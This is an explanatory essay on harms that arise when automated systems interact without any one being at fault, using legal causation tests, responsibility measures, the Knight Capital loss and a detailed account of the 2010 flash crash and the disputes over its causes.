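# Harms from interacting automated systems when no single system is at fault

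## What it means for a harm to have no single culpable system

An automated system is software that acts without a person approving each step. Such systems range from a simple trading rule that sells shares when the price drops to a complicated AI agent, which uses an AI model to plan and take actions such as buying things, writing files or sending messages. These systems interact in markets, on power grids and across the internet, and their reactions to one another sometimes cause an interaction harm, meaning damage that none of them would have caused alone. The best-known example is the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs from many firms helped send US share prices down and back up within minutes.

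After a serious accident, people want to know what contributed to it, who was at fault, and who has to tell the authorities. These are separate questions. Contribution is a factual matter of how the accident happened. Fault, or culpability, is a judgement that somebody did something they should not have done. A reporting duty is a legal obligation on a named party to tell an authority about a defined kind of incident within a set time. A party can have this duty without having contributed to the incident or being at fault, as when a doctor notifies the health department of a measles case.

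Lawyers confuse the first two, too. In *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (2001), the legal scholar Richard Wright criticizes the standard American summary of accident law for using "legal cause" to cover both the factual question and the question of how far responsibility should extend. The phrase can also confuse juries. Wright cites a study in which a quarter of the people interviewed thought "legal cause" meant the opposite of an illegal cause.

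### Knight Capital, where one firm was at fault

Sometimes the three questions do have a single answer. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, found in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) that a technician copying new code onto the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to market had missed one. That server still held a disused function called Power Peg, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Years earlier Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once it had filled an order, and nobody had retested the function since. So when 212 customer orders came in, the eighth server kept sending orders without limit, which led to 4 million trades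 in 154 stocks.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but nobody acted on them. During trading, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too.

Each of those 4 million trades had a counterparty, and many counterparties were presumably automated too, but nobody needed to investigate them. The event would not have happened without Knight's faulty installation, while removing any one counterparty would only have led Knight's server to trade with someone else. Fault was just as easy to assign, because Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have averted the event. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying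 the findings, according to NYU's *Knight Capital Americas LLC* case record.

The rule that Knight broke requires brokers to have controls on their access to the market. The SEC's order dated the breach from July 2011, more than a year before the loss. This matters for later cases because it means Knight was at fault before it had harmed anyone.

### Three sellers, then four

Suppose a market can absorb 100 units of selling before its price collapses, and several firms each run a program that sells 40 units when the price falls. Each program does what its owner wants, breaks no rule, and sells an amount that the market could easily absorb by itself. Then bad news causes a small dip in the price, which triggers all the programs at once.

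Suppose three sellers each bring 40 units to market, and the total of 120 makes the price collapse. Under the usual legal test of causation, the but-for test, a defendant's action caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If any one seller had stayed out, only 80 units would have arrived, which the market could have absorbed. Each seller is therefore a but-for cause of the collapse, although none has done anything wrong.

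With a fourth seller, the total is 160 units. If any one seller were removed, 120 units would still arrive and the price would still collapse, so no seller is now a but-for cause of the crash. Yet the four sellers together produced it, and it is deeper than the crash with three.

One possible repair to the but-for test is to describe the harm more precisely. The market was 60 units over its limit, and without any one seller it would have been 20 over, so each seller is a but-for cause of a collapse of that exact depth. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* notes that if the description is detailed enough to handle every awkward case, everything seems to become a cause of everything else.

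Wright defends a different repair, the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition contributed to an outcome if it belonged to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without it. Call the sellers A, B, C and D. A, B, C and the market's limit of 100 form a sufficient set, because the three sellers' combined 120 units exceed the limit. Without A, only 80 units remain in the set, which is too few, so A contributed. D's sales don't change this result, because D is not in the set. The same reasoning applies to B, C and D, so the test counts all four as contributors.

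Under the test, a fifth firm that sat idle that morning is not a contributor, because adding it to a set or removing it never changes whether the set is sufficient. A firm whose sell orders arrived only after the collapse is not a contributor either. Wright gives the similar case of a fire that reaches a house after another fire has already burned it down.

The same pattern appears in *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a 1904 New York case that Wright uses. Twenty-six mills each let a trivial amount of sewage into a creek, and the combined stench ruined a landowner's property downstream. No mill's share was enough to cause the damage, and probably none was necessary for it. The court held: "No one defendant caused that injury. All of the defendants did cause it."

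Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, objects that reasoning from sets of causes lets a court find causation where the defendant's conduct was neither a but-for cause nor sufficient for the harm. This describes each of the four sellers. But the alternative is to hold that none of the four firms contributed to a crash made up of their orders, which seems worse. Courts mostly agree, at least for actions rather than failures to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists liability where any two of three factors would have sufficed, which is a smaller version of the four-seller case. Weigand's objection is also much weaker if saying that a firm "contributed" does not accuse it of anything.

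NESS gives only a yes or no answer. *Responsibility and Blame*, by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, offers a measure of degree, under which a voter is less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one. A voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the number of other votes that would have to change before that voter's choice became decisive. In the 6–5 vote, *k* is 0 and each winning voter scores 1. In the 11–0 vote, five others must switch first, so each scores 1/6. For the sellers, *k* is the number of others that would have to stay out of the market before one seller's 40 units became decisive.

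| Sellers | Units sold | Units sold if one stays out | But-for causes | NESS causes | Degree of responsibility of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 80 | all 3 | all 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 160 | 120 | none | all 4 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 200 | 160 | none | all 5 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 400 | 360 | none | all 10 | 1/8 |

As the crash gets bigger, each participant's share of responsibility for it gets smaller.

### From contribution to fault

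These numbers don't measure fault, because they don't depend on what anybody knew. Chockler and Halpern measure fault with a separate quantity, the degree of blame, which is the responsibility an agent should have expected to bear given its beliefs. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) illustrates the difference with a firing squad of ten in which one marksman has the live bullet and nobody knows which. That marksman's responsibility for the death is 1 and everyone else's is 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

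For example, a firm might think it 90% likely that nobody else runs a program like its own, and 10% likely that three others do. If it is alone, there is no crash and its responsibility is 0. If there are three others, its responsibility is 1/2. Its degree of blame is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1/2, or 0.05. A firm that knew about the other three would have a degree of blame of 1/2 for running the same program.

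A firm can keep its score low by never looking for possible harms. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) sets out the standard view that people are morally responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. Negligent ignorance is no excuse, however. An executive can be responsible without having foreseen the particular mishap, if the executive should have known that mishaps of that kind were likely. So the sellers may not stay innocent, because a firm that has seen one crash of this sort will find it harder to plead ignorance at the next.

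Thompson (1980) mainly discusses what he calls the problem of many hands: when many people contribute in different ways to what an organisation does, it is difficult even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. He wrote about government officials, but the description fits Knight Capital reasonably well. A technician missed a server, managers had never required a second check, compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls without considering that the order router might malfunction, and a chief executive had signed a defective certificate. The SEC did not have to choose among them because they all worked for a firm that it could charge, whereas the four sellers have no common employer.

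Thompson describes a common excuse in these cases, which he calls the excuse from alternative cause: "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." A defendant who says this is arguing that his act fails the but-for test. Thompson replies that if the excuse clears one person, it clears each of the others in turn, so nobody is responsible. He concludes, much as Wright does, that the causal test has to change to cover such cases.

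In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias identified a separate difficulty that arises even with one machine and one owner. People normally hold a machine's operator responsible if it works as specified, and its manufacturer if it does not. Matthias argues that this rule fails for machines that keep learning after they leave the factory, because nobody has enough control over what they do. His example is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, who misses an important meeting as a result. Matthias says the manufacturer cannot justly be held responsible because it could not have predicted this. He concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, which a sceptic would say weakens his argument considerably. *Moral Responsibility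 and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

The four sellers' programs cause trouble even though none of them learns. Anyone could read each program and predict exactly what it would do, but no firm could predict from its own code who else would be selling. AI agents may well combine this difficulty with the unpredictability that comes from learning. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, think the responsibility gap widens into an "accountability chasm" where many agents act together, but they propose mapping the causal links between people, organisations and AI systems so that courts can divide culpability among developers, deployers and users.

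In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) sort society-wide harms from AI by a series of questions about accountability, starting with whether any unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If there is no such group, they classify the harm as "diffusion of responsibility", and they count the flash crash as an example. They also tell a fictional story in which competing companies adopt software that manages staff, then software that replaces them. Automated companies close deals faster with other automated companies, so they trade more and more among themselves. Eventually, firms in materials, construction, freight and manufacturing form a loop that needs no human input and gradually uses up the farmland and drinking water that people depend on. The story is not evidence of how likely such an outcome is, but it shows how the harm could come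 from the pattern of trade without any one company intending it.

Somebody usually let the systems interact, though. In the sellers' market, the exchange could see all the orders and could have paused trading at 90 units, and a regulator oversees the exchange. Under what Thompson calls design responsibility, people who know that a structure is faulty and have the power to change it, but don't, may be responsible for the harm that follows, even if it is very large. This seems right, and it limits what "no single culpable system" can mean, because the exchange may be negligent even if all four programs are blameless.

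Thompson warns that a search for the designers tends to raise the problem of many hands again, because some have left, some knew of the defect but could not fix it, and others could have fixed it but did not know about it. He therefore wants organisations to appoint overseers in advance, so that it is clear whom to blame next time. A stock exchange is a natural overseer, but agents from different companies that meet on the open internet may not have one.

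### What a reporting duty has to specify

A reporting duty can leave out fault because its purpose is to inform an authority. It still has to specify who must report, what triggers a report and what causal link is required, and each of these is difficult to specify in the case of the four sellers.

The duty to report could fall on the developer, which made the system, or on the deployer, which put it to use. If all four firms had bought their program from the same supplier, a duty on developers would produce one report that might cover all four firms, while a duty on deployers would produce four reports, each about a sale of 40 units that looks unremarkable by itself.

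The trigger could be a result, such as a loss above a certain size, or it could be misbehaviour by a system. A price collapse in which no program malfunctioned would meet only the first description. In *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), the criminologist Gian Maria Campedelli makes a related distinction between AI agents' conduct that departs from technical or social expectations, conduct that breaks a rule, and conduct that is criminal. A trigger that requires a broken rule would miss conduct that departs from expectations without breaking a rule.

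The causal link is how closely the reporter's system must be connected to the event. If the duty covers only harm that would not have happened without the reporter's system, the three-seller crash produces three reports and the larger four-seller crash produces none. A duty on anyone whose system contributed, in the NESS sense, would produce three reports and then four. Under either rule, each firm must decide whether the duty applies to it, but in its own records it can see only a falling price and 40 units sold, which is the same on both mornings.

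## The 2010 flash crash and the official account of it

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indexes fell by more than 5% in about five minutes and recovered most of that loss almost as quickly. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The SEC oversees trading in shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees trading in futures. Their staffs published a joint report on the crash, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, almost five months later.

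The market the staff described resembles the one with four sellers, but it was harder to analyze. Its programs reacted to one another's trading as well as to the price, and much of the damage came from firms that had stopped trading. Other researchers later disputed the staff's explanation, and US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash.

### Futures, shares and the firms that trade them

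A future is a contract to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The E-Mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and it trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). One contract is worth $50 times the index, so it was worth about $55,000 that afternoon. An investor who owns shares and fears that prices will fall can sell E-Minis as a hedge, because a gain on the futures will offset a loss on the shares.

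Investors can also trade the whole index through SPY, an exchange-traded fund (ETF), which is a fund whose own shares trade on an exchange. SPY holds the shares in the S&P 500. Since the E-Mini and SPY follow the same index, their prices should move together. When they drift apart, arbitrageurs profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the other, which pulls the prices back together. This trading also spreads a sudden fall in one market to the other.

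Liquidity is the ease with which people can trade without moving the price much. It depends partly on depth, which is how much standing orders would absorb. Market makers supply a lot of liquidity by offering to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. They earn the gap between the two prices, called the spread, and avoid holding large positions for long. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second. Many trade much as market makers do, although they need not have a market maker's obligations.

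One such obligation was to display both a buying price and a selling price at all times. In 2010 a market maker that didn't want to trade could meet it with a stub quote, a price that nobody expected anyone to accept, such as an offer to buy a $40 share for one cent.

### From 2:32 to 2:51

Investors were already nervous that morning because of the European debt crisis. The two agencies' *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports that they were moving into safer assets and paying more to insure against a Greek government default. Buyers were also retreating from the E-Mini, where standing buy orders fell from about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, according to Gregg Berman's *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010), a speech on how the SEC did its analysis.

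At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. This was more than all the standing buy orders combined. But new buy orders arrive constantly, so a seller who spreads out the sale can sell far more than the market could absorb at once.

The company left the sale to an algorithm that split the large order into small pieces. The algorithm was set to target 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale took.

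Only two other orders in the previous twelve months had been as large or larger, and one of those came from the same company. For that earlier order, the company combined manual trading with algorithms that considered price and time as well as volume, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, compared with about 20 minutes for the same number on 6 May.

High-frequency traders were among the first buyers, along with arbitrageurs and investors who wanted to hold the contracts. The high-frequency traders accumulated a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, according to the staff's figure reported in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, an article in the trade publication FOW. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these "aggressively", meaning they accepted whatever prices buyers were offering. They were competing with the selling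 algorithm for a shrinking group of buyers. The E-Mini's price fell by about 3% over those four minutes.

The high-frequency traders were also trading heavily with one another. While reducing their holding by about 2,000 contracts, they traded nearly 140,000, over a third of the market's volume. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 alone, they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more. The staff called this a "hot potato" effect because the same contracts passed rapidly from one firm to the next without reaching anyone who wanted to keep them. The price fell another 1.7% in those few seconds.

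According to Berman, standing buy orders had dropped to 15,000 contracts by 2:40 and to about 1,000 at the worst point, under 1% of the morning's level. Traders could easily have missed the change, because the orders they could observe, those within about a tenth of a percent of the current price, had stayed stable for most of the afternoon, and the spread remained narrow even as the price dropped. The orders that disappeared were mostly further below the current price, where they would have cushioned a big fall.

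At 2:45:28 CME's systems stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The pause was triggered by a safeguard against cascades of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. CFTC and SEC staff explained that the safeguard took effect when the next cascade would have moved the E-Mini by more than six index points. During the pause, some of the selling pressure eased and buyers came back. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to climb.

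The selling algorithm was still running. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the remaining 40,000 or so by 2:51, while the price was rising. The size of the order can't explain the crash by itself, because the market absorbed more than half of it without falling. The crash also depended on how many buyers were present and what the other programs were doing.

### How trading volume sped up the selling

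A rule of selling 9% of recent volume fails when the seller's own contracts create that volume. The rule looks cautious because heavy volume usually means that many people want to trade, so a seller can safely sell faster in a busy market and should slow down in a quiet one.

Suppose everyone else in the market trades 10,000 contracts a minute, and the algorithm begins by selling 9% of that, or 900. If the buyers keep what they buy, total volume in the first minute is 10,900. The algorithm then sells 9% of that total, or 981 contracts, in the second minute, and its rate soon settles at about 989 a minute.

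Now suppose the buyers are high-frequency traders who don't want to keep the contracts, and each contract changes hands ten times within the minute, including the algorithm's original sale. The first 900 contracts now add 9,000 to the volume, which reaches 19,000. In the second minute the algorithm sells 9% of 19,000, or 1,710 contracts, and these also change hands ten times.

| Minute | Sold by the algorithm if buyers keep the contracts | Total volume | Sold by the algorithm if each contract changes hands ten times | Total volume |
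|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 10,900 | 900 | 19,000 |
| 2 | 981 | 10,981 | 1,710 | 27,100 |
| 3 | 988 | 10,988 | 2,439 | 34,390 |
| 4 | 989 | 10,989 | 3,095 | 40,951 |
| 5 | 989 | 10,989 | 3,686 | 46,856 |

After five minutes the algorithm is selling about four times as fast as it did at the start, although the number of people who want to own the contracts has not grown. Its calculation doesn't use the price, so a price collapse would not slow the selling.

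If each contract changes hands *m* times, the volume eventually settles at 10,000/(1 − 0.09*m*). With *m* at 10, that is 100,000 contracts a minute, of which the algorithm sells 9,000. Once *m* passes about 11, the volume has no ceiling, and the selling accelerates until the order runs out or somebody stops trading. These numbers are invented, and real traders would not pass on every contract the same number of times, but the example shows that selling a small percentage of the volume can become dangerous if the contracts circulate enough.

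Each half of this loop is harmless without the other. If the algorithm had sold a fixed 900 contracts a minute, the reselling would have raised the volume to 19,000 but left the algorithm's selling rate unchanged. If the buyers had kept their contracts, the 9% rule would have kept that rate near 989. The rule and the reselling are therefore both but-for causes of the acceleration. An engineer who tested either program alone would probably have found nothing wrong with it.

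The staff thought something like this had happened on 6 May. They found that the algorithm sold faster as volume rose, even though the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier sales. They concluded that high trading volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity when prices are moving sharply.

### The spread to shares

Arbitrageurs spread the fall to the share market. As the E-Mini dropped, they bought it and sold SPY, or sold the individual shares in the index, so SPY also fell by about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44. By 2:45:27 it was down more than 6% from its level at 2:41.

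A separate shortage of buyers developed in individual shares just as the E-Mini was starting to recover. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved too far or too fast, which left staff to decide whether to carry on. In interviews that Berman described, they said that they had reached their limits on risk, losses or position size, and that they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real. They could not trade on wrong data, and did not necessarily want to trade even if the data were right.

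Stopping was a sensible precaution for each firm, but when many firms stopped at once, few buyers remained for anyone who still had to sell. Shares in Procter & Gamble, one of the largest companies in the country, went from being down 23% to being down 36% in one minute. Berman calculated that about $25 million of buying at the earlier price would have met the selling in that minute, but nobody provided it. The shares rose by more than 25% over the next five minutes, so anyone who had bought would have made a large, quick profit.

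For some shares, the only buying price still displayed was a stub quote. Many customers had sent market orders, which are instructions to trade at the best price available, whatever it is. Once the ordinary quotes had gone, the best price available to a seller could be one cent, and exchanges' systems automatically matched market orders with stub quotes. In the same way, some buyers paid as much as $100,000 a share.

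About 2 billion shares changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00, over 98% of them within 10% of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at prices at least 60% away from those of moments before. After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel these trades. CFTC and SEC staff had already found in May that about 70% of the securities that had fallen that far were ETFs.

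The cancellations limited the losses, but they did not cover investors who had sold at a 30% or 50% discount, perhaps through a stop-loss order placed to protect themselves. Most prices were back to sensible levels by about 3 p.m., but those investors no longer owned the shares.

### Reconstructing twenty minutes of trading

Regulators were under pressure to explain the crash immediately. Bart Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding the Market Events of May 6th*, issued on 11 May, that "We don't know" was not an acceptable answer. He wanted the agencies to use every tool they had, with outside experts if necessary.

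The preliminary report came out 12 days after the crash. It offered six working hypotheses and findings but no explanation. The six included a link between falling futures and falling shares, a shortage of buyers that automated orders may have worsened, and differences between the exchanges' rules. The staff had found no evidence of hacking, terrorism or a "fat finger" error, in which somebody types the wrong number into an order, but could not completely rule these out.

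CFTC staff had already identified the large seller. About 250 firms handled E-Mini trades for thousands of accounts between 2 and 3 p.m., and the staff looked most closely at the accounts with the ten largest positions on each side of the market. Most of these accounts both bought and sold. One only sold, from about 2:32 to about 2:51, and its sales averaged 9% of the volume.

The staff knew who had sold the most, but not whether those sales had mattered. Berman later pointed out that half of the contracts had gone through while the price was recovering, so it would have been premature in May to say the order had played a leading role. The staff first needed to know how everyone else had reacted to it. They had to collect the orders waiting in each market as well as the completed trades, and ask the firms why they had acted as they did.

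The CFTC needed only a few weeks to assemble the E-Mini data because one exchange held all the orders. CFTC economists could then follow the market second by second and see which kinds of trader were buying from which.

Shares were much harder because they trade on many exchanges and in private venues. Each exchange had its own formats and conventions, and even matching a trade to the price on offer at the time was difficult. A dedicated SEC team started collecting data in June and did not have it all in one database until mid-August. Berman said he could have given his speech months earlier if a consolidated audit trail, a single record of orders across all the markets, had existed before the crash.

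The finished database was still much coarser than the trading. Market experts warned the SEC that nobody could reliably reconstruct events to the millisecond, because different systems recorded them with different delays. The SEC's staff mostly grouped the data by the minute. Berman thought this was good enough for measuring liquidity, and it probably was, since it let them establish that buyers had disappeared from the E-Mini before they disappeared from shares. It is less useful for determining which firm's program set off another's. Two programs that react within milliseconds can respond to each other thousands of times in a minute, and data grouped by the minute would show only the total.

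Meanwhile, teams from across the SEC interviewed market makers, high-frequency traders, brokers, fund managers and the exchanges. More than 20 people worked on the interviews from June to mid-August, holding three or four a day at the busiest point. They asked each firm to describe how it normally traded and then what it had done that afternoon.

The interviews changed the direction of the inquiry. The SEC's staff had expected to hear a lot about two rules that differed between exchanges and had seemed plausible causes in May, but the firms that had withdrawn from trading generally said that neither rule had hampered them, since they sent their orders directly to each exchange. One rule allowed the New York Stock Exchange to slow trading in a share whose price was moving sharply, while trading continued elsewhere. The other allowed exchanges to stop sending orders to a competitor that was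 slow to respond, and two of them had done this to NYSE Arca, the main exchange for ETFs, shortly before 2:40.

The firms had an obvious interest in describing their withdrawal as prudence, and nobody could check their reasons as the staff could check their orders. Still, the staff interviewed the firms that had stopped buying, and the accounts agreed with one another. Without the interviews, the staff would have seen orders disappear from the data and had to guess why.

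The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* gives the final report's release date as 30 September, 147 days after the crash. The fall it covers lasted from 2:41 to 2:45 p.m. The public saw the report on 1 October, when the chairmen of the SEC and CFTC announced it (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*).

### A cause, and no culprit

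The final report identified the sell order as the start of the chain of events. The staff concluded that when a market is under stress, a program that executes a large order without regard to price can trigger extreme movements, and that its interaction with other trading programs can quickly drain the market of buyers. Berman insisted that the claim was about how the order had changed other traders' behaviour over several minutes. He thought critics had missed the point by looking for a match between each of the algorithm's sales and each drop in the price.

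Berman rejected both the view that high-frequency trading firms had directly caused the crash and the view that they steadied prices. In shares, 17 such firms accounted for between 40% and 50% of the value traded on 6 May, about the same as on the days around it. About half of their orders accepted a price someone else had offered and half waited for others to accept theirs, so the firms used up roughly as much liquidity as they supplied. Their programs switched to net selling in the 15 minutes before 2:45, as the rest of the market did, and traded considerably less afterwards.

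People read this account very differently. In *Crash Cart* (2010), his statement on the final report, Chilton wrote that "there was no one culprit", and he listed bad news from Europe, high volatility and a lack of buyers before the order. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010), published the same day, gave the cause as "One big, bad trade". In a later history, the SEC Historical Society wrote that the report had identified a futures algorithm as the culprit.

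Chilton's reading is closer to what the staff found. A trigger is one cause among several, and the staff also described a market that had lost more than half its buy orders before the sell order arrived. They did not calculate what would have happened without the sell order, or with it in a calmer market. So their account better supports the claim that the sell order contributed to the crash, in the sense of the NESS test, than the claim that the crash would not have happened without it.

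The staff also did not find anyone at fault. The report did not name the seller, which FOW noted was widely reported to be the fund manager Waddell & Reed. The law generally forbids the CFTC to disclose such information about individual traders, as the staff had explained in a footnote in May, so omitting the name did not clear the seller. But the staff did not accuse the seller of breaking a rule.

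It is fairly easy to argue that the company was negligent. It had sold a similar amount before with algorithms that took price and time into account, so it knew that safer methods existed, yet it used one that ignored both on a day when the market was obviously under stress. But CFTC and SEC staff had observed that this trader and others had carried out hedges of similar size before. The company could not see how often other firms were reselling its contracts, and there had been no earlier crash of this kind to learn from. Its algorithm also worked as intended, unlike Knight's server, which ran code that Knight had meant to retire. The staff measured the algorithm's share of volume in May at 9%, exactly its target.

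The firms that stopped trading are even harder to blame, because most of them had no duty to keep buying in a falling market. Registered market makers had to display prices, but they could meet that duty with a stub quote of one cent.

The fault may instead lie with the people who designed the market. CME's five-second pause suggests that a well-placed safeguard could stop a cascade, but share trading had no way to pause a single company's shares on every exchange at once. Firms had their own pauses, which began at different times and worked in different ways. Berman compared the result to a stadium in which half the crowd is standing and half is sitting, so that many people can't see the field. The exchanges and the SEC had the power to coordinate those pauses and to ban stub quotes, and the SEC's own staff were writing the report.

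## The dispute over what caused the flash crash

The official account by the CFTC and SEC drew objections almost as soon as it was published. WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* (2016) still listed several suspects, including the mutual fund company that sold 75,000 E-Mini contracts, high-frequency trading, a typing error and Navinder Sarao. Bart Yueshen, a finance professor who had studied the mutual fund company's trading data, wrote in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that researchers still did not understand the true cause.

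Some of these disagreements are factual, such as the one over what kind of orders the seller placed, and better data can settle them. Others are about which of several contributing conditions to call "the cause", and people who agree on every fact can still disagree about that.

### Was the sell order big enough?

The CME, which runs the E-Mini market, was among the first to object. According to strategy+business, it said in a rare press release that it doubted one trade could have had so many ripple effects. The exchange had an obvious interest in making its market look stable, but the order does look small compared with the day's trading. Kyle (2014), in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, put it at about 1.5% of the day's volume. Chris Clearfield and James Weatherall, writing in Nautilus, called it "large but basically unremarkable" and said that the seller, Waddell & Reed, had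 been making similar trades for decades.

The best reply is that the order should be compared with the number of contracts buyers are willing to hold, not with the day's volume, much of which consists of contracts that short-term traders buy and quickly resell. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues measured these holdings using the CFTC's records of every E-Mini trade from 3 to 6 May 2010. They found that high-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a twelfth of the order.

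*Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, by Kyle and the economist Anna Obizhaeva, makes a broader version of this reply. They measure time by the pace of business in each market instead of by the clock, and compare the selling in five crashes between 1929 and 2010 with large orders that institutions routinely carry out. On this scale, the crash orders were outliers large enough that they could have caused the crashes. This is a good answer to the claim that the 2010 order was unremarkable, but it does not show that the order was enough by itself, since the same company had earlier sold at least as much without causing a crash.

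Nanex, a firm that sells market data, raised a different objection, arguing that the seller never accepted a price that a buyer was already offering, but only posted its own offers and waited. That would make it harder to blame the seller for pushing the price down. But in *The flash crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) used data from the seller, Waddell & Reed, and found that half of its orders were market orders, which do accept buyers' prices, so Nanex was wrong about at least half of the orders. The other half were limit orders, which set a worst acceptable price and may have to wait. Outsiders could not easily have checked this, because the exchange's public data do not identify who placed an order.

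According to an article on doc.surf, Nanex also had a rival explanation, that high-frequency traders overloaded the exchanges with batches of orders priced too far from the market to trade, perhaps to slow down their competitors. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, provide some evidence against this. They found that E-Mini message traffic on 6 May was not dramatically different from traffic on 9 August 2011, the busiest day for messages in CME's history, when trading was orderly. They also found that orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange kept responding to price changes in Chicago within about 8 milliseconds, as usual, until CME paused trading. An overload might still have mattered elsewhere, since Nanex found delayed quotes for a number of shares on the New York Stock Exchange.

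### Toxic order flow

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011), in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, think the trouble started well before the sell order. Market makers lose money when they trade with better-informed traders, because the price tends to move against them afterwards. Easley and colleagues call order flow "toxic" when this risk is high. They argue that the flow grew more toxic in the days and hours before the crash, and that the crash might not have happened if market makers had kept trading.

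Nobody can observe what traders know, so VPIN measures the imbalance between buying and selling instead. If informed traders are active, they should mostly be trading in the same direction, which increases the imbalance. VPIN divides trading into buckets of 40,000 contracts, about a fiftieth of a normal day's volume. It counts all the contracts traded in a given minute as buying if the price rose in that minute and as selling if the price fell. The imbalance in a bucket is the difference between buying and selling as a share of the total, and VPIN is the average imbalance over 50 buckets. It ranges from 0, when buying and selling are equal in every bucket, to 1, when each bucket contains only buying or only selling.

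Easley and colleagues reported that VPIN had reached the highest level in the E-Mini's history by 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the large seller began. Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated it from CME's records and found that it was about 0.53 just before the crash, a level it had exceeded on 26 earlier days since January 2008. In their calculation, it reached its record only after the crash. The result depends slightly on where the first bucket starts, so they tried 400 starting points, and none gave a record before the crash.

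Andersen and Bondarenko also found that VPIN rises automatically when trading is heavy. For example, if 2,000 contracts trade each minute, a bucket of 40,000 contracts takes 20 minutes to fill. If the price rises in 11 of those minutes and falls in 9, VPIN counts 22,000 contracts as buying and 18,000 as selling, an imbalance of 0.1. If heavy trading fills the bucket within one minute, all 40,000 contracts count as buying or all count as selling, so the imbalance is 1, even if buyers and sellers were equally eager. Between 2:40 and 2:55 p.m. on 6 May, buckets were filling in less than a minute, so VPIN would have risen sharply whatever the true balance was. When they used blocks of equal volume instead of one-minute blocks, the measure did not reach extreme values around the crash.

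Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, replied that their critics "attack a methodology we do not advocate". By then they had adopted a newer way of sorting trades into buys and sells. But Andersen and Bondarenko had also tested that version of VPIN and found that its level just before the crash had been exceeded on 49 earlier days. Their follow-up, *Assessing Measures of Toxic Order Flow and Early Warning Signals*, found that the newer method sorted trades less accurately than a standard rule. The critics seem to have the stronger argument. Easley and colleagues also had a stake in the measure, since they had submitted the algorithm to the US patent office and proposed a futures contract based on it.

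The measure is a poor warning signal, but the idea behind it may still be right. Market makers may well have left because they feared that the sellers knew something they didn't. Andersen and Bondarenko also calculated a version of the measure that lets buying and selling cancel out over time. In that version, selling increasingly outweighed buying from about 1 p.m., an hour and a half before the large order.

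### How high-frequency traders behaved

Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts by their trading on the three days before the crash. Some accounts bought and sold all day while keeping their holdings small. The researchers classified the 16 most active of these accounts as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. They then compared second-by-second changes in each group's holdings with changes in the price to see whether the relationship was different during the crash.

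The study found that the market makers' trading behavior changed, but it found no significant change in the high-frequency traders' behavior while the price was falling. This counts against the popular story that trading programs went out of control that afternoon.

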